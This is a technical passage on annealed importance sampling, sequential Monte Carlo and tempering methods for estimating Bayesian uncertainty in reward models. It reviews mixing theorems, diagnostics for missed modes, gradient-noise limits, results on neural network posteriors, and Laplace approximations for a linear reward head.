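The theorems also don't cover SMC's resampling. In Neal's test, resampling would have helped by duplicating the few samples in the narrow mode as their weights grew. But the final samples in that mode would all have descended from about 27 ancestors, which leaves an error of nearly 20 percent in the ratio of the narrow mode's mass to the wide mode's. Some proofs guarantee fast convergence for SMC, but according to Chehab and colleagues, they rely on strong assumptions, such as treating distant modes as disjoint sets. Resampling also can't help when a mode holds only 10⁻⁵⁰ of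 the probability while samples can still reach it, because there will almost certainly be no sample there to duplicate.

### Chains that can return to high temperatures

An AIS run passes through each temperature once, while the exchanges in parallel tempering give samples repeated chances to move between modes. Simulated tempering also gives repeated chances, but uses a single chain that moves up and down the temperatures at random. For some targets, these two methods find every mode quickly.

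Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions*, give four conditions that together guarantee fast convergence, meaning that the time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem:

1. The sampler moves efficiently within each mode at every temperature.
2. The hottest chain moves easily between the modes.
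3. Distributions at neighbouring temperatures overlap enough for exchanges.
4. No mode has a far smaller share of the probability at the higher temperatures than at the lower ones.

The last condition holds automatically when the modes are mirror images of each other. It also holds for two Gaussians of equal width but different masses. Woodard and colleagues prove that tempering converges fast in that case with 2M temperatures in M dimensions. Their path raises the whole density to the power β, so it approaches a flat distribution at high temperatures. This may explain why tempering succeeds in their case and fails in Chehab and colleagues' example, where the modes also have equal widths but the path starts from a Gaussian placed on one of them.

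With unequal widths, the fourth condition fails. In a companion paper, Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, consider an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviations σ₁ > σ₂. The narrow mode's mass relative to the wide one's at inverse temperature β is approximately

(σ₂/σ₁)^(M(1−β))

For Neal's target, with the extra factor of 2^β for its unequal masses, this gives 128^β/64 again. The ratio falls exponentially with the dimension M. If one mode is five-sixths as wide as the other, the ratio at β = 0.5 is 0.04 in 35 dimensions and about 10⁻⁴⁰ in 1,000. Woodard and colleagues prove that parallel and simulated tempering both take exponentially long on this mixture, whatever temperatures the user chooses. The same mechanism explains an earlier result that tempering is exponentially slow on the Potts model,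 a simplified model of magnetism, when each site has three possible states.

Ge, Lee and Risteski (2018), in *Simulated Tempering Langevin Monte Carlo II*, prove both positive and negative results on whether a more sophisticated algorithm can do better. When the target is a mixture of identical, shifted copies of one well-behaved peak, simulated tempering with Langevin moves produces good samples in polynomial time. The method doesn't require knowing where the peaks are, but its running time depends on the mass of the smallest one. The result also holds if the target differs from such a mixture by a bounded factor.

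If the peaks can have different widths, no algorithm that only queries the density and its gradient at chosen points can offer the same guarantee. Ge and colleagues construct a target whose density is everywhere within a factor of 2 of an equal mixture of two Gaussians, one with twice the variance of the other. Outside a certain ball, the target is indistinguishable from the wide Gaussian alone, so queries there give no information about the narrow peak or the direction of the ball. In d dimensions, finding the ball takes a number of queries exponential in d, and with fewer, the samples stay at least 0.3 from the target in total variation. The result also covers AIS, SMC and parallel tempering, because they all obtain their information about the posterior through such queries.

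This is a worst case, and the modes of a real reward model's posterior may be easier to find. Ordinary training finds networks that fit well using the same kind of information. But the theorem means that any guarantee for a sampler has to come from some known property of reward networks rather than from a general theory of tempering.

### Detecting a missed mode

The argument for AIS depends on users being able to tell when it fails. The ESS can reveal a missing mode only if at least one run reaches it. If a fraction p of runs reach a mode, N runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. A user would need about 110 runs for a 95 percent chance of reaching Neal's narrow mode at least once, and about three million for a mode that one run in a million reaches.

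Repeating the whole procedure can miss the same problem, because every repetition starts from the same prior and follows the same path. On Guo and colleagues' four-mode mixture, for example, AIS estimates clustered tightly around 20 percent of the true value. Checking them against a second method didn't help much, because thermodynamic integration gave a similar answer of 24 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The spread did reveal a problem on another two-dimensional target, where AIS estimates averaged three times the true value and had a standard deviation more than twice that average.

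Parallel tempering is no easier to check. Its users usually watch how often the chains accept exchanges, but Woodard and colleagues show that this rate can be high while the sampler misses a narrow mode. Plots of a chain's history can't show a region the chain has never visited. Even the Gelman-Rubin diagnostic, which compares chains to detect separate modes, works very poorly when few starting points lead to one of the modes.

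**Comparing the samples with ordinary training.** A developer can train several copies of a reward network in the usual way and see whether any of them fits the data much better than the AIS samples do. In the example with 60,000 comparisons, posterior samples from the better region should fit worse than that region's best network by about λ = 30 log units in total. Samples stuck in the simpler region would fit worse than that network by about 610, so the difference would be obvious. The check takes little compute compared with AIS, but it can find only solutions that ordinary training reaches, and it doesn't measure their posterior mass. If a missed mode fits the data no better than the sampled one but scores new responses differently, it would show up only in the reward differences.

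**The marginal likelihood.** AIS estimates of the log marginal likelihood are usually too low, and this bias can be useful. The average weight Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of p(D), and taking logarithms pulls averages down, so

E[log Ẑ] ≤ log p(D)

Large overestimates are also rare. Ẑ is never negative and has expected value p(D), so the probability that log Ẑ exceeds log p(D) by more than b is at most e^(−b). The chance that it is too high by 5 or more is therefore below 1 percent. If one set of runs gives a log marginal likelihood of −29,500 and another gives −29,880 on the same data with the same prior and likelihood, the second set almost certainly missed some of the probability mass. In Neal's 100-run subset, the estimate was 0.000228 and the true value was 0.000744, so the logarithm was 1.2 too low.

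A user can therefore vary the schedule or the moves and trust the highest estimate most. This method fails when every variant misses the same mode, because the user can't tell how far the highest estimate is below the true value without also having an upper bound.

### Running the path in both directions

Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, obtain an upper bound by using simulated data. For a reward model, the procedure would go like this:

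1. Draw parameters θ from the prior, and simulate annotators' choices from the Bradley-Terry model with those parameters.
2. Run AIS forwards from the prior to the posterior for the simulated choices. This gives a log marginal likelihood that is probably too low.
3. Start another run at the θ that generated the choices, and take it backwards from β = 1 to β = 0. This gives an estimate that is probably too high.
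4. Compare the two estimates.

The backward run is possible because θ is an exact sample from the posterior, since drawing parameters and then data gives the same joint distribution as drawing data and then parameters from the posterior given that data. The weights of the backward runs average 1/p(D), so taking the logarithm biases the estimate of log p(D) in the opposite direction. The two bounds meet as computation increases, and the average gap between them is at least the KL divergence of the sampler's output from the true posterior.

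In the network example, suppose simulated data led to the same two solutions, and samples could move between them only below β = 0.033. The generating parameters would almost certainly lie in the better region, since it holds nearly all the posterior mass. The forward runs would end in the simpler region and give an estimate 380 log units too low. The backward run would stay in the better region down to β = 0.033 and give an estimate about 132 too high, because that region holds only e^(−132) of the mass at that β. The check would therefore show a gap of about 510 log units.

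A backward run can miss smaller failures. Neal's target allows exact sampling, although it isn't a posterior for simulated data, so we can work out what a backward run would show. Starting from the narrow mode, the run would give an estimate about 3.3 too high, leaving a clear gap of 4.5 between it and the estimate from the 100 misleading forward runs. Starting from the wide mode, it would give an estimate about 1.1 too low, close to the forward estimate. One backward run in three starts in the wide mode and would seem to confirm the wrong answer. Several backward runs, each from its own exact sample, would make this much less likely. With simulated data, this requires several datasets, because each has only one set of generating parameters.

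The larger limitation is that the parameters that generated real preferences are unknown. Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds on real data, and they regard results on similar simulated data as a rough indication without a rigorous guarantee. Rewards from randomly drawn network weights may be very unlike human preferences, and their posterior may lack the modes that cause trouble on the real dataset.

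Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, address this problem by bounding the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the sampler's output and the posterior, again on simulated data. They add a protocol called BREAD for checking whether the simulated experiments are relevant to a real dataset, and build it into Stan and WebPPL, two systems for Bayesian modelling.

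### Checking the error bars themselves

Simulation-based calibration uses the same kind of simulated data, but it tests the sampled values instead of the marginal likelihood. For a reward model, the analyst would resample the draws according to their weights, then rank the true reward difference between two chosen responses among the sampled differences. If the sampler regularly misses a mode that holds a fraction q of the posterior, the true parameters will lie in that mode in a fraction q of the simulations. When that mode gives the pair a clearly different reward difference, the ranks from those simulations cluster at one end of the range.

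This test comes closer to the original question than a bound on a divergence does, because it checks the quantity that a caution discount would use. It also correctly ignores permuted copies. But it takes a lot of compute, since every simulated dataset needs a complete set of AIS runs, and it is weak in the case that matters most for reward models, where a small mode assigns a terrible reward to a response that the other modes rate highly. A mode with 1 percent of the posterior would affect about three ranks in 300 simulations, too few to stand out from ordinary variation.

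A sampler can pass even if its samples don't depend on the data. If it got stuck at β = 0 and returned draws from the prior, the true parameters and the samples would come from the same distribution, so the ranks of any reward difference would be uniform. The analyst can catch this particular failure by also ranking the log-likelihood of the simulated choices, which would be much higher at the true parameters than at draws from the prior.

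## Tempered samplers on neural networks

The argument for AIS requires exact likelihoods, which are slow to compute when the network and dataset are large. Estimating them from small random batches makes both the importance weights and the sampler's moves noisy.

### Noise in the weights and in the moves

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, and a program estimates the average loss at each temperature from a fresh batch of 100. If the loss varies between comparisons with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate is typically off by 0.05, so the total log-likelihood is off by 5,000. With T evenly spaced temperatures, the errors partly cancel, and the final log ω is off by about 5,000/√T. Reducing this error to 1 takes 25 million temperatures and therefore 2.5 billion loss evaluations, as many as in 25,000 passes over the full dataset. Larger batches don't reduce the total number of evaluations.

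Reducing the noise in AIS weights takes a lot of compute, but enough temperatures would do it if the moves were exact. Making the moves exact is the harder problem, because every Metropolis update needs the full likelihood for its accept-reject test. SGLD skips the test, but its moves are then too inexact for ordinary AIS weights.

Zhang, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Annealed Importance Sampling and the Perils of Gradient Noise*, found a way to accept every move and still get correct weights. Their method, differentiable AIS (DAIS), borrows its moves from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats θ as the position of a moving particle. At each temperature, the program draws a random momentum v and moves θ half a step along it. It then adds η times the gradient of log f_t to v, where η is the step size, and moves θ another half step. HMC would now accept or reject the result.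 DAIS always accepts it, and uses the change in momentum in the weight:

log ω = log p(θ_T) + log p(D | θ_T) − log p(θ₀) + ½ Σ_t (|v_t|² − |v̂_t|²)

Here v_t and v̂_t are the momentum before and after move t. The move is reversible and preserves volume, so the program can compute the density of the reversed path directly, and the moves don't have to leave f_t invariant. The average of ω is still p(D).

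The sum helps to measure how much the distribution shrinks over the whole path. As β rises and the distribution narrows, a sample usually lies too far out and picks up speed as the gradient pulls it inwards, which makes the terms negative. The data enter only through the gradients and one likelihood at the end, so computing the gradients from batches is appealing.

### Why gradient noise accumulates

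For Bayesian linear regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that DAIS is consistent with full-batch gradients, meaning that the average of log ω approaches log p(D) as the number of temperatures, T, grows. The gap shrinks like 1/√T at the best step size their theorem allows, compared with 1/T for perfect moves. They also prove that with mini-batch gradients the gap never vanishes, whatever the step sizes.

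The samples always lag behind the moving target, with an error proportional to 1/(Tη²), so reducing this error requires a larger Tη². But gradient noise with total variance V adds η²V/2 to the average kinetic energy |v|²/2 in each move. Over T moves this lowers log ω by Tη²V/2, so reducing the noise error requires a smaller Tη². For example, if η falls in proportion to T^(−1/4), going from 100 temperatures to 10,000 makes the lag error ten times smaller and the noise error ten times larger.

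SGLD avoids this problem because only its samples matter. In each move, gradient noise shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to η², while the noise the sampler adds deliberately shifts them by an amount proportional to η, so the gradient noise is negligible when the steps are small enough. The same is true for the samples in DAIS, but the weights add up the gradient noise from every move, and smaller steps require more moves.

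The effect can be large. In the one-feature example with 10,000 comparisons, suppose β is close to 1, each batch has 100 comparisons, and η equals the posterior standard deviation of 0.02. The mini-batch gradient then has a variance of about 250,000, and each move lowers log ω by 50 on average.

In a simulation with 10,000 observations, 10 coefficients and batches of 100, the gap shrank at the predicted rates with full gradients, but with batches it didn't vanish under any step-size rule that Zhang and colleagues tried. Their proof covers only linear regression, with fresh momentum in every move and weights of this form. They conjecture that AIS-style methods in general are fragile to gradient noise. The practical problem remains even if they are wrong, because the known safe option is to use the full dataset in every move.

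Zhang and colleagues also used DAIS to evaluate image generators, and it performed as well as ordinary AIS. But the unknowns in that test were 50 hidden variables behind a single image, so there was no large dataset to split into batches.

### An effective sample size of 1

In *Humble your Overconfident Networks*, Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied an SMC sampler to image classifiers. The sampler uses mini-batch gradients to make its moves and accepts every move, but it computes its weights from the likelihood of the full training set. When they raised β from 0 to 1 in the usual way, the ESS consistently fell to 1, which they attribute to the high dimension.

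They then fixed the temperature at the number of training images, so β = 1/45,000 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They acknowledge that the sampler no longer targets the true posterior. They call the new target a "cold posterior", but it is extremely hot, since cold posteriors are sharper than the true posterior and this one is flatter.

For these datasets they started from trained networks and ran the sampler for 50 passes over the data, with ten samples for CIFAR-10 and five for CIFAR-100:

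| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.7% | 0.066 | 71.6% | 0.195 |
| Five separately trained networks | 93.7% | 0.054 | 76.3% | 0.141 |
| SMC, β = 1/45,000 | 91.2% | 0.050 | 71.3% | 0.100 |
| SMC, β = 1 | 88.6% | 0.070 | 67.6% | 0.136 |

The flattened version has the lowest calibration error on both datasets, but accurate sampling from the flattened posterior can't explain this. At β = 1/45,000, the likelihood factor is exp(−L), where L is the average loss. A CIFAR-10 classifier that gives every class a probability of 10 percent has a loss of 2.30, so a perfect classifier is only ten times as probable at equal prior density. Accurate networks fill a tiny part of any broad prior, so nearly all exact samples from the flattened posterior would be poor classifiers.

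An accuracy of 91 percent therefore means the samples were still close to the trained networks where they started. Millard and colleagues also noticed that the validation loss could begin to rise if the sampler ran too long, and they stopped it by hand. The better calibration probably comes from averaging over perturbed copies of an overconfident network. That may be useful, but the size of the perturbation depends on when the user stops the sampler, so the spread among the copies is not an estimate of posterior uncertainty.

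The collapse at higher β is weak evidence against tempering, because the weight update differs from the correct one. In AIS and SMC, the factor for one temperature step is

p(D | θ_(t−1))^(β_t − β_(t−1))

Millard and colleagues instead give the update as

p(D | θ_t)^(β_t)

The exponents in the correct version add up to 1 over the whole path, while those in the second version add up to 13 if β rises evenly over 25 steps. Once β stops changing, the correct exponent is zero, but the second version keeps multiplying in the likelihood at every step. The second version also leaves out the momentum terms that a sampler without an accept-reject test needs.

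If two networks' average losses differ by 0.001, their total log-likelihoods on 45,000 images differ by 45. Multiplying the weights by the full likelihood even once gives the better network e⁴⁵ times as much weight, so we should expect this update to produce an ESS of 1. With the correct ratio and a step of 0.01 in β, the better network gets only 1.6 times as much weight. A correct sampler with an adaptive schedule would need many steps, but its ESS wouldn't collapse to 1 at each step.

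Even so, a correct sampler would probably not have reached the posterior in 50 passes. The earlier Gaussian example with 512 parameters took about 150 SMC steps with perfect moves, and these networks are far larger. The supporting results give accuracy, loss and ECE at β = 1, but no ESS values. Millard and colleagues describe the ECE at β = 1 as still better than that of ordinary training, which is true on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it is slightly worse.

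### Adding data instead of raising β

*Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (Millard, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, uses the full weight ratio, including the momentum terms. It studies how much of the dataset an SMC sampler needs at each stage. Most of its schedules increase the amount of data during the run, which has much the same effect as raising β.

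They trained a network with 61,706 weights on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for 200 iterations. With HMC moves, four of the six schedules gave these results:

| Data used | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset throughout | 98.00% | 10,659 s |
| 500 images, then the full dataset for the last tenth of the run | 97.84% | 1,536 s |
| Batches added one at a time, each with its own rising β | 97.70% | 7,683 s |
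| 500 images throughout | 97.55% | 453 s |

The abrupt schedule takes about a seventh as long as the full one and loses 0.16 percentage points. On FashionMNIST, it loses nothing. The schedule closest to tempering takes five times as long as the abrupt one and does slightly worse.

This comparison is incomplete for judging a reward model's error bars. Going from 500 images to the whole dataset at once is like raising β from about 0.01 to 1 in a single step. After such a jump, the sampled networks can be accurate without having the right spread. In the 2026 experiments, Millard and colleagues measured accuracy, loss and running time, but not calibration or the ESS, so we can't tell how the faster schedules affect the uncertainty.

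### Full posteriors on small networks

Long runs with exact likelihoods are possible, and the best-known ones didn't use tempering. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on neural networks, spreading the computation for each sample over many processors. Researchers have since used such runs mainly as a benchmark for methods that need less computation. Millard and colleagues cite them as evidence that neural network posteriors are often far from Gaussian and have several modes.

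Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, give the clearest evidence that a tempered sampler can reach the full posterior of a small network. They used 1,000 MNIST images and a network with about 7,900 weights. Their SMC sampler chose its temperatures adaptively and made HMC moves, with an accept-reject test on all the data. With 32 samples, the accuracy depended on how far each HMC move travelled:

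| Length of each move | Passes over the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 906 | 82.1% |
| 0.02 | 2,040 | 84.9% |
| 0.1 | about 16,000 | 85.5% |

A long HMC run without tempering reached 85.4 percent, with almost the same loss. This agreement suggests that both methods sampled much the same distribution, although both could have missed the same modes. The longest SMC run took half an hour on 32 processor cores. With 100,000 images instead of 1,000, the same number of passes would take about two days, and a narrower posterior would need more passes.

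Adding more short runs doesn't make up for each run being too short. With moves of length 0.005, Liang and colleagues added independent SMC runs to go from 32 samples to 128, and accuracy rose only from 82.1 to 83.0 percent. They prove that the squared error of their combined estimate shrinks in proportion to the total number of samples, but the constant in that bound can be very large when the runs are short. The proof also assumes that the likelihood never falls below some positive value. A network with unbounded weights violates this assumption because it can make the observed labels arbitrarily improbable.

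Another test used a mixture of two 16-dimensional Gaussians of equal width, holding 20 and 80 percent of the probability. SMC converged with 16 HMC moves at each temperature, while HMC without tempering did not converge. This fits the theoretical result that tempering works well when the modes have equal widths.

Liang and colleagues tested AIS itself only on a much smaller problem, a logistic regression with 15 coefficients and 690 credit applications. They used 40 temperatures, spaced as in one of Neal's examples, and the ESS stayed above half the number of samples. With the same number of samples, the AIS estimates of the posterior means were about as variable as those from standard Markov chains, and more variable than those from SMC. Fitting a reward head on frozen features is the same kind of problem, but with thousands of coefficients.

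### What happens when time is short

In their main comparison, Liang and colleagues gave every method about as much time as it takes to train one network. The task used 1,200 MNIST images of the digits 0 to 7 and a network with 6,320 weights. The unfamiliar test images were the digits 8 and 9, white noise, and familiar digits with noise added.

They measured uncertainty by epistemic entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the earlier example, where half the posterior gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1, the epistemic entropy is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If every parameter setting gives 0.5, it is zero. It is also always zero for a single network, because the average of one prediction is that prediction.

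| Method | Passes | Accuracy | Entropy, correct | Entropy, misclassified | Entropy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 160 | 92.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten trained networks | 176 | 92.4% | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| SMC, full posterior | 173 | 79.7% | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| HMC, full posterior | 160 | 78.4% | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.598 |
| Long HMC reference run | 20,000 | 93.6% | 0.097 | 0.410 | 0.713 |

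Both samplers of the full posterior lose more than 12 points of accuracy when they stop this early, and their uncertainty estimates are wrong too. SMC's entropy on unfamiliar images is only about a sixteenth of the reference run's, probably because resampling makes copies that short moves can't separate. The HMC chains are still scattered, and their predictions differ on almost all images, including ones they classify correctly. An unconverged sampler can therefore give error bars that are too narrow, as SMC does here, or too wide, as HMC does.

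The ten trained networks match the accuracy of a single network but have only about a sixth of the reference run's epistemic entropy on unfamiliar images. If the reference run's estimate is accurate, a caution discount based on such an ensemble would be much too small.

The reference run had not fully converged either. Liang and colleagues give its length as 200,000 passes in their text but 20,000 in their main table. Their detailed results support the table, because the run with 20,000 passes has an accuracy of 93.6 percent. A run ten times as long reached 94.8 percent, and one with 1.8 million passes reached 95.1 percent. In one of these longer runs, the epistemic entropy on misclassified images was 0.49 instead of 0.41. So even on 1,200 images, the uncertainty estimate had not converged after more than a hundred times as many passes as ordinary training uses.

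### Anchoring to a trained network

Liang and colleagues' solution is to make the target easier. They first train a network in the usual way, giving parameters θ*. Then they replace the original prior, a Gaussian centred on zero with variance v, by a Gaussian centred on θ* with variance s·v. If s is small, the samples start near a good solution and have little distance to travel. With s = 0.1, the digit task gives these results:

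| Method | Passes | Accuracy | Entropy, misclassified | Entropy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored SMC, 10 samples | 170 | 92.2% | 0.129 | 0.202 |
| Anchored SMC, 8 runs of 10 | 178 | 93.3% | 0.273 | 0.378 |
| Anchored HMC, 10 samples | 160 | 93.0% | 0.265 | 0.459 |

Accuracy recovers completely, and the epistemic entropy is much closer to the reference run's than the ensemble's is. But the samplers now converge to a different distribution. The training data determined θ*, so the anchored prior already depends on that data, and the likelihood uses it again. The narrower prior also makes solutions far from θ* much less probable.

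For reward models, the most important loss of uncertainty is in directions that the data don't constrain. In the earlier example with thoroughness and length, an anchored prior with s = 0.1 leaves the uncertainty about the thoroughness weight almost unchanged but cuts the standard deviation of the length weight from 1 to 0.32. It also centres the length weight on the value that training happened to produce. The variance for answers of different lengths and the caution discount both fall to a tenth of their previous values.

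The IMDb experiments show how strongly the choice of prior variance affects the result. A frozen language model turned each of 25,000 film reviews into 768 numbers, and the samplers drew the 1,538 weights of a linear classifier. Liang and colleagues ran anchored HMC with s = 0.1 and two prior variances on the same training data. Accuracy was 86.7 percent with v = 1/40, the value Izmailov and colleagues had selected, and 88.9 percent with v = 1. A single trained network reached 88.0 percent. On unfamiliar text, such as reviews of household appliances and strings of Latin filler, the larger variance raised the epistemic entropy by a factor of 60 to 100.

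In the IMDb experiments, ensembles don't always give lower uncertainty than anchored samplers. On appliance reviews with v = 1, ten separately trained networks had an epistemic entropy of 0.045, compared with 0.022 for eight anchored SMC runs together and only 0.0005 for a single run. Each run had ten samples, which must have been nearly identical. Liang and colleagues give no reference values for the entropy on these texts, so we don't know which figure is closest to that of the full posterior. Their ECE values for IMDb, around 0.39, can't be used to decide, because an ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities), and that square root is only about 0.29 here.

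### Choosing how tight the anchor should be

The user has to pick s, and good calibration on familiar data is a poor guide. On CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues sampled a linear classifier on frozen image features, with 80 anchored HMC chains. The unfamiliar images in this table are photographs of house numbers:

| s | Accuracy | ECE | Entropy, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.84% | 0.007 | 0.25 |
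| 0.1 | 90.83% | 0.015 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 90.82% | 0.035 | 0.61 |

Accuracy is the same in all three rows. ECE is best with the tightest anchor, which also gives the least uncertainty on unfamiliar images, but ECE was computed only on familiar images. A developer who tuned a reward model this way would be using data without unusual answers to set the error bars on unusual answers.

Liang and colleagues suggest choosing s by cross-validation and mention the marginal likelihood as an alternative. Cross-validation on ordinary comparisons has the same weakness as ECE. The marginal likelihood is worse. Lotfi and colleagues warn that it can favour a model that predicts new data less well, and here the prior is built around θ*, which training chose for its high likelihood. Averaging the likelihood over a wider region can hardly improve on its value at θ*, so maximizing the marginal likelihood would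 push s towards zero and shrink the error bars to almost nothing.

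## Annealing a small reward head

Exact likelihoods are slow to compute for a whole reward network, but fast if only the last layer is treated as uncertain. A developer can freeze the language model, store the features it computes for each response, and infer only the linear head that turns those features into a reward. AIS is most workable in this case, though simpler methods also do well.

### A posterior with one mode

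Let φ(x, y) be the features of response y to prompt x, and let zᵢ be the features of the preferred response in comparison i minus those of the rejected one. If each weight in w has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance v, the Bradley-Terry model gives

log p(w | D) = −|w|²/(2v) + Σᵢ log σ(wᵀzᵢ) + constant

The curvature of the negative of this function is a matrix called the Hessian:

H(w) = I/v + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · zᵢzᵢᵀ, with pᵢ = σ(wᵀzᵢ)

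Along any direction u, the curvature of the negative log posterior is |u|²/v + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(uᵀzᵢ)². The first term is positive and the second can't be negative, so the function curves upwards in every direction at every w. The posterior is therefore log-concave and, with its Gaussian prior, has exactly one mode, so a sampler has no low-density region to cross.

Tempering only multiplies the sum by β, so every distribution along the path also has one mode. Chehab and colleagues found that tempering can create a second mode partway along the path even when the target has only one, but this requires a target that isn't log-concave.

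### The Laplace approximation

At the mode ŵ the slope is zero, so a second-order expansion of the log posterior leaves only the curvature term. This gives the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on ŵ with covariance H(ŵ)⁻¹. For two responses with feature difference u = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), the reward difference has approximately

mean ŵᵀu and variance uᵀH(ŵ)⁻¹u

The earlier error bars for thoroughness and length, 0.02 and 1, came from this formula. With 512 features and 100,000 comparisons, a graphics processor can compute H in well under a second. Hahami and colleagues recommend a Bayesian last layer for their caution discount partly because the layer's Gaussian posterior fits their formula. Each response requires one extra multiplication by a d × d matrix, where d is the number of features.

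In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) use the exact Hessian for a head of about 512 parameters on a frozen language model, and choose new comparisons by their predicted variance. They note that the Hessian of a whole network can be too large to store and may have negative curvature in some directions. A linear head with a Gaussian prior avoids both problems.

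*RewardUQ* uses a simpler version that leaves the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) out of H. These factors change whenever the weights do, so omitting them makes H much easier to update as new labels arrive. But it also treats each comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. In the example, the standard deviation for thoroughness falls from 0.02 to 0.01, while the one for length stays at 1, so multiplying all the error bars by the same constant can't correct both. The printed formulas for ŵ and H also imply different priors, because the first averages the loss over comparisons and the second sums it.

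*RewardUQ* also gives each response its own error bar, √(φᵀH⁻¹φ). Features that describe only the prompt inflate this error bar because they cancel in every zᵢ, so their weights keep the full prior variance.

### An annealing run on 512 weights

A feasible AIS run on such a head could go like this:

1. Run the language model once on every response and store the feature differences. For 100,000 comparisons and 512 features, they take up about 205 megabytes.
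2. Find ŵ and H(ŵ). Use them to set the sampler's step sizes. Along a direction where the data add curvature h, the standard deviation at inverse temperature β is about 1/√(1/v + βh).
3. Do a few pilot rounds to place the temperatures at equal distances along the path, then fix the schedule.
4. Draw 1,000 weight vectors from the prior, each with log ω = 0.
5. At each temperature, add the increase in β times the exact log-likelihood to log ω. Then make one HMC move of five gradient steps, with an accept-reject test on all the comparisons.
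6. At β = 1, normalize the weights and compute the mean and variance of the reward differences of interest.

If the data narrow every direction fifty-fold, each run needs about 15,700 temperatures by the earlier Gaussian calculation. The 1,000 runs then take about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, or roughly half an hour on a processor that sustains 10 trillion per second. With 4,096 features and the same narrowing, they would take a little over a day. Most of the saving in computation comes from step 1, because recomputing the features would multiply the arithmetic in each pass over the data by more than a hundred million, even with a small language model of 70 million parameters and responses of 500 tokens.

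With ideal moves, the ESS would be about 370, enough to estimate a variance to within about 7 percent. The developer should check the ESS, repeat the runs to see whether log p(D) is stable, and compare the variances with those from Laplace. Bidirectional runs on simulated preferences are also more informative for the head than for a whole network, because the head's posterior has one mode for any data, while simulated data can fail to reproduce the modes of a network's real posterior.

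Four of the five premises in the argument for AIS look sound for this head. The annealing path takes a manageable amount of compute, enough runs can correct for imperfect equilibration, the likelihoods are exact, and the checks are likely to reveal a failure. The fifth premise, that the preference model is right, is a separate question.

### Reliable where it is least needed

Neal considers AIS most attractive for distributions with isolated modes or for estimating normalizing constants. A linear head's posterior has no isolated modes, so an ordinary HMC chain can start at ŵ, use the same step sizes and stay at β = 1. If HMC needs 100 gradient evaluations per effective sample, which is probably more than a nearly Gaussian posterior requires, AIS needs about 2,000 times as many. SMC would reduce the gap to less than tenfold, but it would still use extra computation to reach a region that the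 developer has already found.

The posterior over a whole network's weights has separate modes, so tempering can help more there than with a small head. But annealing a whole network also takes a lot of compute, and a set of runs can miss most of the posterior without any sign that it has done so. This dilemma doesn't apply to every model.

A small head can have several modes if it represents more than one kind of annotator. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a mixture of linear rewards, each with its own Gaussian prior, learned from rankings. With two groups and pairwise choices, the probability of a choice would be

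a · σ(w₁ᵀz) + (1 − a) · σ(w₂ᵀz)

where a is the first group's share. The logarithm of this sum is not concave in the weights. Swapping the groups gives a harmless copy of the same solution, but there may also be quite different ways of dividing up the annotators that fit about equally well. The features are still cached and the likelihood is still exact, so this seems the best place to try AIS or SMC on preference data. The theoretical results on modes of unequal width still apply, and success isn't guaranteed.

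### What AIS could still add

**Skewed posteriors.** The Laplace approximation is poor when the preferences are nearly separable, meaning that some feature almost always predicts the winner. Suppose annotators make 20 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of a single feature, and always choose the response with more of it. Any large weight then fits well, and only the prior stops the weight from growing. With a prior standard deviation of 3, numerical integration gives:

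| | Centre | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Chance that the weight exceeds 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 3.8 (mode) | 1.38 | 1.1 to 6.5 | 3% |
| Exact posterior | 4.5 (mean) | 1.56 | 2.1 to 8.1 | 11% |

A caution discount based on the Laplace variance would be 22 percent too small. AIS would correct this, but so would HMC.

Ordinary HMC doesn't directly provide the marginal likelihood p(D). The Laplace approximation does, and in this example its estimate is only 4 percent too low. But if a head had a hundred independent directions like this one, the errors would multiply and the estimate would be too low by a factor of about 65. AIS could correct this with little computation by starting from a broadened version of the Laplace approximation instead of the prior, because the path would be much shorter. The starting distribution needs heavier tails than the Laplace Gaussian because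 the Gaussian's tails are thinner than the posterior's.

A developer could use p(D) to compare sets of frozen features, much as Friel and Wyse compare sets of covariates in a logistic regression. Using it to choose the prior variance is riskier. Suppose thoroughness and length share a prior variance v, and annotators are evenly split on thoroughness, as before. Then p(D) is proportional to 1/√(1 + 2,500v), so it is about ten times as high at v = 0.01 as at v = 1. Choosing the smaller value would cut the standard deviation for length from 1 to 0.1, even though annotators have not compared responses of different lengths.

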